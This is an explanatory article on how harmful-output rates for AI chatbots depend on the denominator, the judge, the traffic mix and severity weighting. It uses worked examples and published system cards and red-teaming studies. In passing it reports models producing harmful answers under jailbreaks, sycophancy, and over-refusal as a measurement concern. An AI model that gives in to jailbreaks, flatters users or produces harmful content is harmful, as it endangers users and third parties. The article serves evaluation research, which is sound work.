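# Conditional and unconditional harmful-output rates: what the denominator does to AI safety scores

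## What are the two rates?

A harmful-output rate measures how often an AI language model produces something it shouldn't, such as instructions for building a weapon or abuse aimed at the user. Evaluators calculate it by dividing the number of harmful answers by the number of requests the model received. Some evaluators count only requests for something harmful, which gives a conditional rate that measures how often the model gives a harmful answer when asked for one. Others count every request, harmful or not, which gives an unconditional rate. Safety reports give both rates as plain percentages, often under names that don't identify the denominator. For the same model, one rate can be many times the other even when both are calculated correctly.

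### One model, 100,000 requests

Suppose that a chatbot receives 100,000 requests in a day. Of these, 1,000 ask for something harmful and the other 99,000 do not. The model gives harmful answers to 50 of the 1,000. It also gives harmful answers to 20 of the 99,000, whose senders had asked for nothing of the kind. Three rates follow from these hypothetical counts:

| Rate | Harmful answers | Requests in the denominator | Result |
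|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional rate (c) | 50 | 1,000 harmful requests | 5% |
| Benign-request harm rate (b) | 20 | 99,000 benign requests | about 0.02% |
| Unconditional rate (u) | 70 | all 100,000 requests | 0.07% |

On the same day, the model fails on one in 20 harmful requests, about one in 5,000 benign requests, and about one in 1,400 requests overall.

The 5% conditional rate leaves out 20 of the day's 70 harmful answers. If a fault in the model raised that 20 to 200, the conditional rate would stay at 5%, while the unconditional rate would rise from 0.07% to 0.25%. The weakness of the unconditional rate is that it depends on the share of requests that ask for harmful things. This harmful share (h) is 1% here, and a short formula relates it to the three rates.

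### Requests, responses and judges

A request is whatever a user sends to the model. A response is what the model returns, either text or, for models that can operate software, an action such as sending an email. In a long conversation, it is less obvious what to count as one response. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study of ChatGPT traffic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) count assistant turns, which are single replies by the model.

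A request is harmful if it asks for content or an action that the evaluator's policy forbids, and benign otherwise. These definitions don't depend on the requester's motive. A security trainer and a thief can send the same request for a sample phishing email, and the evaluator usually cannot tell them apart.

A harmful output is a response that the evaluator's policy or judge classes as harmful, whatever the request was. The judge is the person or program that labels each response. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The judge was a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe) in 39 papers, a language model with written instructions in 35, a program that searched for stock phrases of refusal in 14, and people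 in 13. Many papers combined several of these.

The choice of judge can change the measured rate considerably. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. One classifier flagged 1.9% of the responses as harmful and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 7.7%, while a researcher labelling by hand flagged 5.0%. The gap came partly from errors, such as the moderation tool flagging refusals that mentioned bombs, and partly from different definitions of harm. In one of their examples, a model asked to write fake news produces a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack. Two published rates with the same denominator may therefore differ by a few percentage points because of the judges alone.

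A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. A model can also answer without refusing and still do no harm, so a refusal is not the opposite of a harmful output. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report issued with the model, describes training the model to give such answers, called "safe-completions". The model helps as much as the policy allows. For example, it might explain a biology topic in general terms but leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

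None of the three rates measures over-refusal, the refusal of benign requests. A model that refused all 100,000 requests would score zero on every rate and be useless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore plots the safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

Production traffic is the requests that real users send to a deployed model, as opposed to requests that an evaluator writes or selects for a test. Researchers rarely work with all of it. For most of their experiments, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business customers, conversations with file attachments and requests sent through OpenAI's API.

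### The names in use

The words "conditional" and "unconditional" rarely appear on the figures themselves. The commonest name for a conditional rate is attack success rate, or ASR, which 66 of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues report. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for one forbidden behaviour at a time. An attacker prepares N test prompts meant to draw the behaviour out of the model. A judge J then marks each response 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and the attack success rate is the average mark:

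ASR = (1/N) × [J(response 1) + J(response 2) + … + J(response N)]

All N prompts are meant to elicit harm, so the denominator includes no benign requests. The prompts often contain a jailbreak, wording designed to get around the model's safety training. When they do, the attack success rate is a conditional rate under one particular attack, and it can be far higher than the rate for the same requests in plain words.

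A harmful-output rate can be the percentage of individual answers that are successful attacks, or the percentage of requests with at least one successful answer among several attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state which they report. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests ten times and succeeds exactly once with each, the rate is 10% when counted by answers and 100% when counted by requests.

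The conditional rate is also called the violation rate. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a public ranking that the company retired in January 2025, ordered models by how many seriously harmful responses they gave to 1,000 prompts. Almost all of the prompts were written to provoke harm. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had 8 violations (0.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 67 (6.7%).

OpenAI publishes the share of responses that were acceptable rather than the share that were harmful. It calls this the safe completion rate in the Astra card, and it labelled a similar score "not_unsafe" in the GPT-5 card. Subtracting either score from one gives a harmful-output rate, as Williams and colleagues do when they compare models. The result is only roughly a conditional rate like the one in the example above, because OpenAI built the test set, Challenging Prompts, from production conversations that earlier models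 had answered badly. The condition is therefore that the conversation is hard, which is narrower than the request being harmful and may not coincide with it. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

Unconditional rates are usually called prevalence or incidence. In epidemiology, prevalence counts existing cases of a disease and incidence counts new ones, but Williams and colleagues use the words more or less interchangeably for the share of assistant turns that show a given kind of misbehaviour. They report it per 100,000 turns because the percentages are awkwardly small. Using another OpenAI model as judge, they found that 63.4 turns per 100,000 (0.0634%) showed harassment and 4.6 (0.0046%) showed extremism in production traffic for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model in the example above would have an incidence of 70 per 100,000.

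### Where the measures came from

Social-media companies were publishing unconditional rates years before chatbots had a mass audience. In 2018, Facebook released its internal data on rule enforcement for the first time. In *Hard Questions*, Schultz (2018) explained the measure the company cared about most, prevalence, which is views of rule-breaking content divided by views of all content. Because prevalence counts views rather than posts, a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one. Schultz's reason for counting views was that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour, even though the second stays up longer.

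Meta defines prevalence as the estimated number of views of violating content divided by the estimated number of all views. A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content. Meta acknowledges that this treats harm as proportional to views, and that a small percentage of a very large number of views can still be a lot of harm. In its *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022), Meta still prefers prevalence as the answer to the question "How safe is the platform?"

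YouTube (2021) followed in April with the violative view rate, the share of all views on the site that go to videos breaking its rules. Its announcement, *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company estimates the rate by having human reviewers check the videos in a sample of views, excluding spam. A chatbot's reply normally has one reader, so counting its replies is comparable to counting views on YouTube or Facebook.

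Early tests of language models also measured harm that nobody had asked for. In 2020, models mostly continued text and did not take instructions. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often their continuations were toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or worse. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, cut each in half and gave the first half to the model. A commercial toxicity detector scored both halves and the model's continuations. It rated 21,744 of the openings as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the non-toxic ones.

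The 50% figure is a rate per 25 tries. The rate per single try could be as low as 2.7%, since 25 independent tries at 2.7% give an even chance of at least one toxic result. Gehman and colleagues also drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, because toxic sentences are rare online and a random sample would have contained few. Half of the full sentences therefore scored as toxic, and the counts imply that at least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" openings were the first halves of such sentences. The experiment showed that innocuous text could set off toxic output, but it did not measure how often this would happen to a typical user.

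By 2023 developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and researchers began studying how well the refusals held. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a set of 520 short requests for things such as malware, fraud and disinformation, with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They wrote 50 requests by hand, then had a language model without safety training generate more, ten at a time, from five randomly chosen examples. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen prompt collections, notes that only AdvBench's creators decided which requests were harmful. It also reports that safety-trained models refused almost all of the requests as written, but that adding text designed to defeat the training raised the attack success rate above 80% on some models. The conditional rate for the same 520 requests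 can therefore be near zero or above 80%, depending on whether such text is added. AdvBench remains the most reused data set in the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed.

Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024 to try to make such figures comparable. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. The researchers summarised the usage policies of four AI developers and used the summary to write behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. They also fixed the length of the model's response, because they had found that this setting alone could change an attack success rate by up to 30%. Neither AdvBench nor HarmBench contains benign requests, so scores on them cannot measure the harm that Gehman and colleagues had looked for using innocuous text.

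At least one developer, OpenAI, now publishes both kinds of figure. Its Astra card gives safe completion rates on Challenging Prompts, as well as results from a deployment simulation, which replayed more than 54,000 past internal coding tasks with the new model. OpenAI had already done something similar for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In 2025 it reported that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for its predecessor, and that the prevalence of sycophancy in live traffic had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

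## How are the two rates related, and when do they rank models differently?

Every request is either harmful or benign, so the unconditional rate is the sum of two parts. In the chatbot example, harmful requests contribute 1% × 5% = 0.05% and benign ones 99% × 0.02% ≈ 0.02%, which together make the 0.07%. In general, with h as the harmful share:

u = h × c + (1 − h) × b

This is an instance of the law of total probability, the rule that the chance of an event is the average of its chances in separate cases, weighted by how often each case occurs. The formula holds regardless of how the model works or what its users want, but only if the evaluator puts every request in exactly one class and uses the same judge for both classes. A developer that takes c from a benchmark and b from its own logs can't safely combine them if each came from a different judge.

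Rearranging the formula gives u = b + h × (c − b), a straight line in h. The unconditional rate u equals b when the harmful share h is zero and rises to c as h approaches 100%. A test made up entirely of harmful requests therefore measures c. If harmful requests are rare, real traffic is near h = 0, where b can affect u as much as c does.

### Dilution

If several models face the same requests and never give a harmful answer to a benign one, adding benign requests to the denominator makes every model look safer but can't change which looks safest. In this case b is zero for every model, so the formula simplifies to u = h × c. Since h is the same for all of them, every conditional rate is multiplied by the same constant. With a harmful share of 1%, models with conditional rates of 2% and 10% have unconditional rates of 20 and 100 per 100,000, so the second model's rate is still five times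 the first's.

The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 0.08. A reader told that one model is harmless 99.98% of the time and the other 99.90% could easily think they are equally safe. The models also keep the same order if b is above zero but equal for all of them, although the ratio between their rates moves closer to one. With b at 0.02% for both models, the rates become about 40 and 120 per 100,000, a ratio of three.

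Dilution is more misleading when someone follows a single model over time. Suppose benign traffic doubles from 99,000 to 198,000 requests a day, while 1,000 harmful requests still arrive and 50 of them still get harmful answers. If b is zero, the unconditional rate halves, from 50 to 25 per 100,000, although the model hasn't changed and users receive as many harmful answers as before. If the model also gives harmful answers to 0.02% of benign requests, the daily number of harmful answers rises from 70 to 90 while the rate falls from 70 to 45 per 100,000. A developer could report either drop as an improvement in safety when only benign traffic had changed. Readers can catch this if the developer also publishes the number of requests.

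### Models that differ on benign requests

When two models face the same traffic, the difference between their unconditional rates is:

uA − uB = h × (cA − cB) + (1 − h) × (bA − bB)

If Model A is better on both kinds of request, both terms are negative and A has the lower unconditional rate whatever the harmful share, h. The ranking can depend on h only if each model is better on a different kind.

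Suppose that Model A gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests and 0.10% of benign ones, while Model B gives them to 10% and 0.02%. Perhaps A refuses strictly but too often encourages users' paranoid beliefs, and B is easier to talk into writing malware but steadier in ordinary conversation. On a benchmark of harmful requests, A's failure rate is a fifth of B's. To find the harmful share at which their unconditional rates are equal, set the two formulas equal:

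h × 2% + (1 − h) × 0.10% = h × 10% + (1 − h) × 0.02%

Moving the benign terms to the left and the harmful terms to the right gives:

(1 − h) × 0.08% = h × 8%

The left side is the extra harm that A does on benign requests, and the right side is the extra harm that B does on harmful ones. Solving for h gives the crossover, h*:

h* = (bA − bB) / ((bA − bB) + (cB − cA)) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 8) ≈ 1%

B has the lower unconditional rate below this share, and A has the lower rate above it. The table gives harmful outputs per 100,000 requests, and the first number in each sum counts those from harmful requests.

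| Harmful share of traffic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 + 100 = 110 | 50 + 20 = 70 |
| about 1% (the crossover) | 20 + 99 = 119 | 99 + 20 = 119 |
| 5% | 100 + 95 = 195 | 500 + 19 = 519 |

B's advantage on benign requests is a hundredth of A's advantage on harmful ones. At the crossover, there are a hundred benign requests for every harmful one, so the two advantages cancel.

Classifiers also make two kinds of error, and machine-learning researchers can compare them using cost curves. As *Elaboration on Two Points* explains, a cost curve plots a classifier's expected cost as a straight line, against an axis that combines how common the two classes are with how costly the two errors are. Comparing the lines shows when one classifier beats another, so the researcher doesn't need to know the true class mix in advance. Similarly, someone choosing between A and B only needs to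 know whether h is above or below 1%. If h is clearly 0.1% or 10%, a rough estimate is enough.

The crossover is sensitive to small errors in b, however. If A's true benign-request harm rate were 0.06% rather than 0.10%, h* would fall from 1% to 0.5%. A judge could produce that error by wrongly flagging four in every 10,000 of A's harmless answers. The formula uses only the difference between bA and bB, so the judge's mistakes cancel out if they are equally frequent on both models, but not if A's style of answering causes more of them than B's.

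### Models with different traffic

So far both models have faced the same requests. When developers measure unconditional rates in production, each model faces requests from its own users, and this difference can reverse a ranking even when one model is better on every kind of request.

Take a new pair. Model P gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests and 0.01% of benign ones. Model Q does worse on both, at 8% and 0.02%. P's users send harmful requests 2% of the time, and Q's users only 0.5% of the time. The formula gives:

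P: 2% × 5% + 98% × 0.01% ≈ 110 per 100,000

Q: 0.5% × 8% + 99.5% × 0.02% ≈ 60 per 100,000

Q appears almost twice as safe because it receives a quarter as many harmful requests per 100,000. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that comes out the same way in every group reverses in the pooled data.

Such reversals occur in real data. In *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020) compared the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in China and Italy early in the pandemic. Italy's rate was lower in every age group but higher overall. Most Chinese cases were people aged 30 to 59, while most Italian cases were people 60 or older, who were more likely to die in either country.

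*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models whose users change their prompts in response to the model. It divides the difference between two models' rates into a common-distribution effect, which compares them on the same prompts, and a composition effect, which comes from the change in prompts. On P's traffic, replacing P with Q raises the rate from 110 to 180 harmful outputs per 100,000, a common-distribution effect of +70. Moving Q to its own traffic then lowers its rate to 60, a composition effect of −120, so the total change is −50. The larger the gap between two models on the same prompts, the more their traffic must differ before the ranking reverses. In this example, Q looks safer than P when the harmful share of its traffic is below about 1.1%.

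OpenAI's data give some idea of how much traffic can affect comparisons between its successive models. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Thinking continue conversations from its own traffic and from that of GPT-5.2, under otherwise identical conditions. In the category of misbehaviour that differed most, one rate was about 2.5 times the other. Rates also varied while a single model was in service, and across categories the median variation within a deployment was greater than the median change between one model and the next. The researchers caution, however, that OpenAI was also updating its system prompts (its standing instructions to the model) during those periods. A modest difference between the production rates of two models may therefore have little to do with the models.

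#### Standardisation

The remedy is to calculate both models' rates for the same mix of requests. Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace it to an actuary named Neison, who spoke to the Statistical Society of London in January 1844. A previous speaker had proposed comparing districts by average age at death. Neison objected that no two districts had the same age distribution, and calculated what a district's average would have been if its age distribution had matched London's.

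To standardise a death rate, a statistician takes the rate in each age group, multiplies it by that group's share of a chosen standard population, and adds up the results. With harmful and benign requests in place of age groups, the formula is the one for u, except that every model gets the same h:

standardised rate = h(standard) × c + (1 − h(standard)) × b

Applying it to P and Q gives the following rates per 100,000 requests:

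| Mix of requests | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own traffic | 110 | 60 |
| Standard mix with 0.5% harmful | 35 | 60 |
| Standard mix with 1% harmful | 60 | 100 |
| Standard mix with 2% harmful | 110 | 180 |

P now has the lower rate whichever standard the evaluator picks. The rates vary threefold with the standard, so none of them is the "true" rate for either model. In *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)* (1995), Curtin and Klein of the US National Center for Health Statistics explain that age-adjusted death rates are likewise artificial and useful only for comparison with others on the same standard. To measure the actual size of a problem, they recommend the crude rate, which corresponds to a model's unconditional rate on its own traffic.

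The choice of standard is partly a matter of convention. When the World Health Organization proposed a new standard population, Ahmad, Boschi-Pinto and colleagues (2001) conceded in *Age Standardization of Rates* that there was no conceptual reason to prefer one standard to another. But Curtin and Klein say the standard should not differ too much from the populations under study. By that test, an even mix of harmful and benign requests would be a poor standard for comparing two general-purpose chatbots if nearly all of their users' requests are benign.

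No choice of standard gives a fair ranking of models A and B, because B ranks better when 0.5% of the standard's requests are harmful and A ranks better when 5% are. Curtin and Klein describe the same situation in the death rates of white men in the United States in 1960. Below the age of 40, the rates were lower in metropolitan counties than elsewhere, and above 40 they were higher. They advise against standardising when two standards give different answers, and recommend comparing the groups directly. For language models, that means publishing c and b separately, so that readers can work out the crossover.

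Sometimes a developer knows a model's overall rate and its harmful share but not how its failures divide between the two kinds of request. Indirect standardisation can still compare the model with a reference model if someone has measured c and b for the reference. With P as the reference, P's rates on Q's traffic would produce 35 harmful outputs per 100,000. Q produced 60, about 1.7 times as many. Keiding and Clayton warn that the method has important faults when used to compare several populations. Each ratio depends on the traffic of the model being compared with P, so the ratios for two such models aren't directly comparable.

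Replaying the same conversations with each model has much the same effect as direct standardisation. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final reply for each of 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The three models' rates are therefore based on the same mix of requests, although that mix is a few years old.

Standardisation also removes the model's effect on what people ask, which a developer may want to count. If firm refusals drive away people with harmful requests, they partly explain the model's low share of harmful requests, but a standardised rate doesn't reflect this. Von Kügelgen and colleagues distinguish direct from total effects. The direct effect of switching models holds the requests fixed, while the total effect includes any change in what people ask. A standardised rate is the better guide to which model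 is safer with the same users, but it can't be used to predict what will happen to a service whose users change along with the model. Neither rate includes the harm that results if the users who leave take their requests to another company.

### Different kinds of harmful request

A conditional rate is an average over different kinds of harmful request. Two models can receive the same share of harmful requests, produce no harmful output on benign ones, and still rank differently on the two rates if the test set contains a different mix of harms from the traffic.

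Suppose every harmful request asks for either help making weapons or an abusive message to send to someone. Model X is strict about weapons and lax about abuse, while Model Y handles abuse requests better than weapons requests. The test's designers care most about weapons, so 80% of their prompts are about weapons, compared with only 10% of harmful requests in real traffic.

| | Model X | Model Y |
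|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on weapons requests | 1% | 9% |
| Failure rate on abuse requests | 12% | 6% |
| Conditional rate on the test set | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| Conditional rate in traffic | 10.9% | 6.3% |

If 1% of all traffic is harmful, X's unconditional rate is 109 per 100,000 and Y's is 63, the reverse of their order on the test. Y has the lower rate whenever weapons requests make up less than about 43% of harmful requests. Fixing h doesn't prevent this reversal, so a standard mix must also specify the kinds of harm. The same applies to b, since benign requests for medical advice and for computer code may produce harmful outputs at very different rates.

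In one example, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats benchmark failure rates as conditional probabilities and multiplies them by how common each category of content is in the real world. Failure rates had looked similar across categories, but the weighting greatly changed which categories appeared to pose the most risk. The ranking of the models stayed the same. This is what one would expect if the same model does best in every category, because no common set of weights can then put it behind another model. X and Y change places because each does better in one category.

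Researchers know little about how closely the usual benchmarks match the harmful part of real traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between real users and chatbots. On two measures of similarity, one based on shared words and the other on a neural network's representation of meaning, benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The paper concludes that evaluators cannot infer anything about deployment from a clean benchmark result without a further assumption linking the two. The conclusion is fair, but the comparison is of limited use here because an adversarial benchmark should differ from ordinary conversation. X and Y require a comparison between benchmark prompts and real harmful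 requests, and the paper acknowledges that no large public collection of real adversarial traffic seems to exist.

### Severity

All of these rates count a rude message and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one harmful output each. To compare models by the damage they are likely to do, an evaluator can replace each count with its expected damage:

expected damage per request = h × c × (average damage of a harmful answer to a harmful request) + (1 − h) × b × (average damage of a harmful answer to a benign request)

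Weighting harmful outputs by the damage they do can reverse a ranking again. At a harmful share of 0.5%, Model A produced 110 harmful outputs per 100,000 and Model B produced 70. If a harmful answer does five times as much damage when someone asked for it, perhaps because that person is more likely to use it, A's 10 answers to harmful requests count as 50, and its total is 150. B's 50 count as 250, and its total is 270. A now has the lower total, as it would for any weight above about two. An evaluator who thinks harm is worse when it reaches people who asked for nothing harmful could choose a weight below one, which would increase B's lead.

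Severity affects the comparison in the same way as the mix of requests. Multiplying the weight by five lowers the crossover for A and B from 1% to 0.2%, because each harmful request then counts five times as much. Cost curves use this equivalence. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a comparison of methods for judging medical forecasts, describes their horizontal axis as combining the class mix and the costs into one quantity. An evaluator unsure of both h and the weights can therefore test a range of values for their combined effect without estimating each one separately.

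The choice of severity scale also matters. In X and Y's traffic, X gives weapons advice in response to 0.1% of harmful requests and writes abuse in response to 10.8%, while Y does so for 0.9% and 5.4%. X has the lower expected damage only if weapons advice is more than 6.75 times as damaging as an abusive message. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) uses weights of one third, two thirds and one for low, medium and high severity, with a discount for answers that carry disclaimers. Before any discount, the most severe answers on that scale count three times as much as the mildest. Y would therefore have the lower expected damage, even if most people would think a usable weapon design far more than three times as bad as an insult.

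*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports the average severity of harmful responses alongside its other scores. The denominator of this average counts only harmful responses, so a model with one very serious failure scores worse than a model with a thousand slightly less serious ones. Multiplying the average severity by the harmful-output rate gives the expected damage per response.

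A severe answer also does no physical damage if nobody acts on it, so in *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying severity by the likelihood that someone carries out the harm. This could reverse the order of X and Y again. Suppose a weapon would do 100 times as much damage as an abusive message, but users act on the weapons advice only a twentieth as often. The weight then falls from 100 to 5, below the threshold of 6.75, and Y becomes the less damaging model.

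## Which requests count as harmful, and how common are they?

Both the conditional rate, c, and the harmful share, h, depend on which requests the evaluator calls harmful. Evaluators use at least four conditions. A request for a phishing email could enter a test set because the sender plans to rob someone, because the text asks for something the policy forbids, because someone has worded it to get past the model's safety training, or because an earlier model wrote the email when it shouldn't have. The resulting scores are averages over different requests, though they look alike in a safety report. Only a score based on what the text asks for corresponds to c in the formula.

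### Four conditions

AILuminate, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, comes closest to selecting requests by the sender's intent. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), it mainly measures how prone a model is to respond hazardously to malicious or vulnerable users. Evaluators can't observe a real person's intent, so the benchmark's designers had to invent users. MLCommons acknowledges that the prompts aren't real and says it made them clear-cut and easy to assess, so the imagined users' purposes are obvious. The benchmark also covers requests without malice, such as a vulnerable user's question about suicide.

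The current version has over 24,000 prompts per language in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons publishes half of them for practice and keeps the other half private for official tests. Each prompt is a single message, and the model replies once. Most grades compare the model with a reference system. A "Good" model gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and a "Very Good" model gives less than half as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which allows violations in under 0.1% of responses. A reader therefore can't work out a "Very Good" model's conditional rate without knowing the reference system's.

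*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the same benchmark by its text, as prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour. Both descriptions fit because the designers wrote each user's purpose into the prompt. In real traffic, a user's intent often doesn't match the text, as with the security trainer's phishing email. A thief can also send a harmless message, such as a question about what a bank's genuine emails look like.

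Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests the text condition more directly. Its Claude Opus 4.6 system card lists separate evaluations for "violative" and benign requests, and Anthropic has harder versions of both. These tests select requests by what they ask for, regardless of who might send them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower share of harmless replies to single messages than for Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The size of that drop therefore depends on how many of the test's requests are about drugs.

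Other tests use prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. AILuminate has a draft jailbreak version, with the same hazard categories as the ordinary benchmark, that measures how much a model's safety falls under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on the ordinary benchmark, but that safety fell for every model tested with jailbreaks. Attackers use the most effective wordings they can find, so the failure rate on their prompts measures how a model copes with skilled opponents, whereas most people who want something forbidden may simply ask for it.

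OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other models wrote these jailbreaks when instructed to attack earlier GPT models. OpenAI also runs attackers that adapt over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed, so the score falls as more attempts are allowed.

OpenAI chose the conversations in its Challenging Prompts set based on how earlier models handled them. It first used the set in 2025 because recent models were scoring close to perfect on its standard test of forbidden requests. Both tests cover several languages, and the newer one consists largely of conversations with many turns. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called these conversations representative of production data, though it also said it had designed the set to be harder. In later cards, it describes them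 more accurately as representative of *challenging examples* from production data. The set's official name, Production Benchmarks, could still lead a reader to mistake its failure rate for the failure rate in production.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) divides the set into nine categories. GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 82.2% of the harassment conversations and 97.9% of those about violent crime. The harassment cases OpenAI collected from earlier models may be harder, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is generally worse at handling harassment than violent crime.

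### Testing models on their predecessors' failures

A test built from one model's failures is biased against that model. Suppose that an old model and a new one each fail on 500 of the same 10,000 harmful requests, and that 200 of the failures are on the same requests. Both have a conditional rate of 5%. An evaluator then builds a test from the old model's 500 failures:

| Requests in the test | Old model fails | New model fails |
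|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| The old model's 500 failures | 100% | 40% |
| The new model's 500 failures | 40% | 100% |

Each model looks much safer than the other on the requests the other failed. A test made up of the old model's failures leaves out the 300 requests that only the new model gets wrong.

The bias is usually smaller than this, because a model's answers vary between attempts. The old model may handle some of the 500 requests correctly when the evaluator runs it again. If every request had the same chance of causing a failure, the model would fail on only about 5% of those 500 the second time. The bias comes from the failures that recur, which are also the ones most worth fixing.

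OpenAI acknowledges this problem with its fixed jailbreak set. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse fewer of the attacks than Astra does, which the company says is expected because the attacks were meant to work on earlier models. Training could add to the gap, since a developer that knows its old model's weak points can train the new one on similar prompts. To check whether Astra also resists attacks it wasn't trained on, OpenAI had half of each set written by an attacker whose prompts it had not used in training. This reduces the chance that Astra does well only because it memorised defences, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

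A newer model doesn't always do better on such a test. In the figures that Williams and colleagues compiled for Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.1 had a higher failure rate than GPT-5 in eight of the nine categories and tied in the other. Two models can be compared more fairly if both came after the failures were collected, because the test cases then don't come from either one. OpenAI introduced Challenging Prompts before it released GPT-5, but it doesn't say which models the test cases came from or whether it has since added newer failures.

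The test also changes over time. In the figures that Williams and colleagues took from the GPT-5.4 card, GPT-5.1 failed on 16.3% of conversations about non-violent wrongdoing. In the GPT-5.5 card, its failure rate in what appears to be the same category is 1.0%. OpenAI warns that scores in different cards are generally not comparable, because it reports the latest versions of older models and its graders, policies and data sets change. Any of these could explain the difference. A reader who compares an old model's score from one card with a new model's score from the next could mistake a change in the test for a change in safety.

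The same drift affects jailbreak tests. The GPT-5 card reported that gpt-5-thinking gave acceptable answers to at least 99.5% of the prompts in every category of StrongReject, which inserts a known jailbreak into an ordinary forbidden request. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced StrongReject with a harder test in which attackers adapt over a conversation. Replacing easy tests helps developers keep finding faults, but a developer's reported failure rate can then stay flat or rise while its models become safer.

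### Requests that are hard to classify

Requests are easiest to sort by their text when they ask for something plainly forbidden. Dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses, are harder. A nurse or a would-be poisoner might ask how a pathogen spreads, and the danger depends on how much detail the model gives. OpenAI cites this as a reason to judge whether the output is safe rather than sort users into good and bad. An evaluator can judge the output without deciding whether the request was harmful, but must still decide that to calculate c.

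Suppose that, in the earlier example of a chatbot with 100,000 requests a day, 1,000 of the 99,000 benign requests are dual-use security questions, and that these produce 10 of the 20 harmful answers to benign requests. A stricter evaluator moves all 1,000 into the harmful class:

| | Dual-use counted as benign | Dual-use counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share (h) | 1% | 2% |
| Conditional rate (c) | 50 of 1,000 = 5% | 60 of 2,000 = 3% |
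| Benign-request harm rate (b) | 20 of 99,000 ≈ 0.02% | 10 of 98,000 ≈ 0.01% |
| Unconditional rate (u) | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The stricter definition makes the model look safer on both kinds of request, even though its answers are the same. The unconditional rate, u, stays the same because it depends only on which outputs the judge calls harmful. An evaluator who measures u directly therefore needs to classify requests only to find out which kind of request the harmful outputs come from.

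The classification can also change how a model compares with others. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model helped with dual-use and benign security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. A general willingness to help with security work would explain both results. That willingness raises the conditional rate if an evaluator counts dual-use tasks as harmful, but lowers the over-refusal rate if they count as benign.

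#### Translating hateful text

A judge can misclassify an output, such as a translation, because of the words in it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on the hate category of Challenging Prompts, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI investigated and attributed the score to requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its policy allows such translations. A journalist might need one to report on a threat, or a moderator might need one to decide whether to remove a post.

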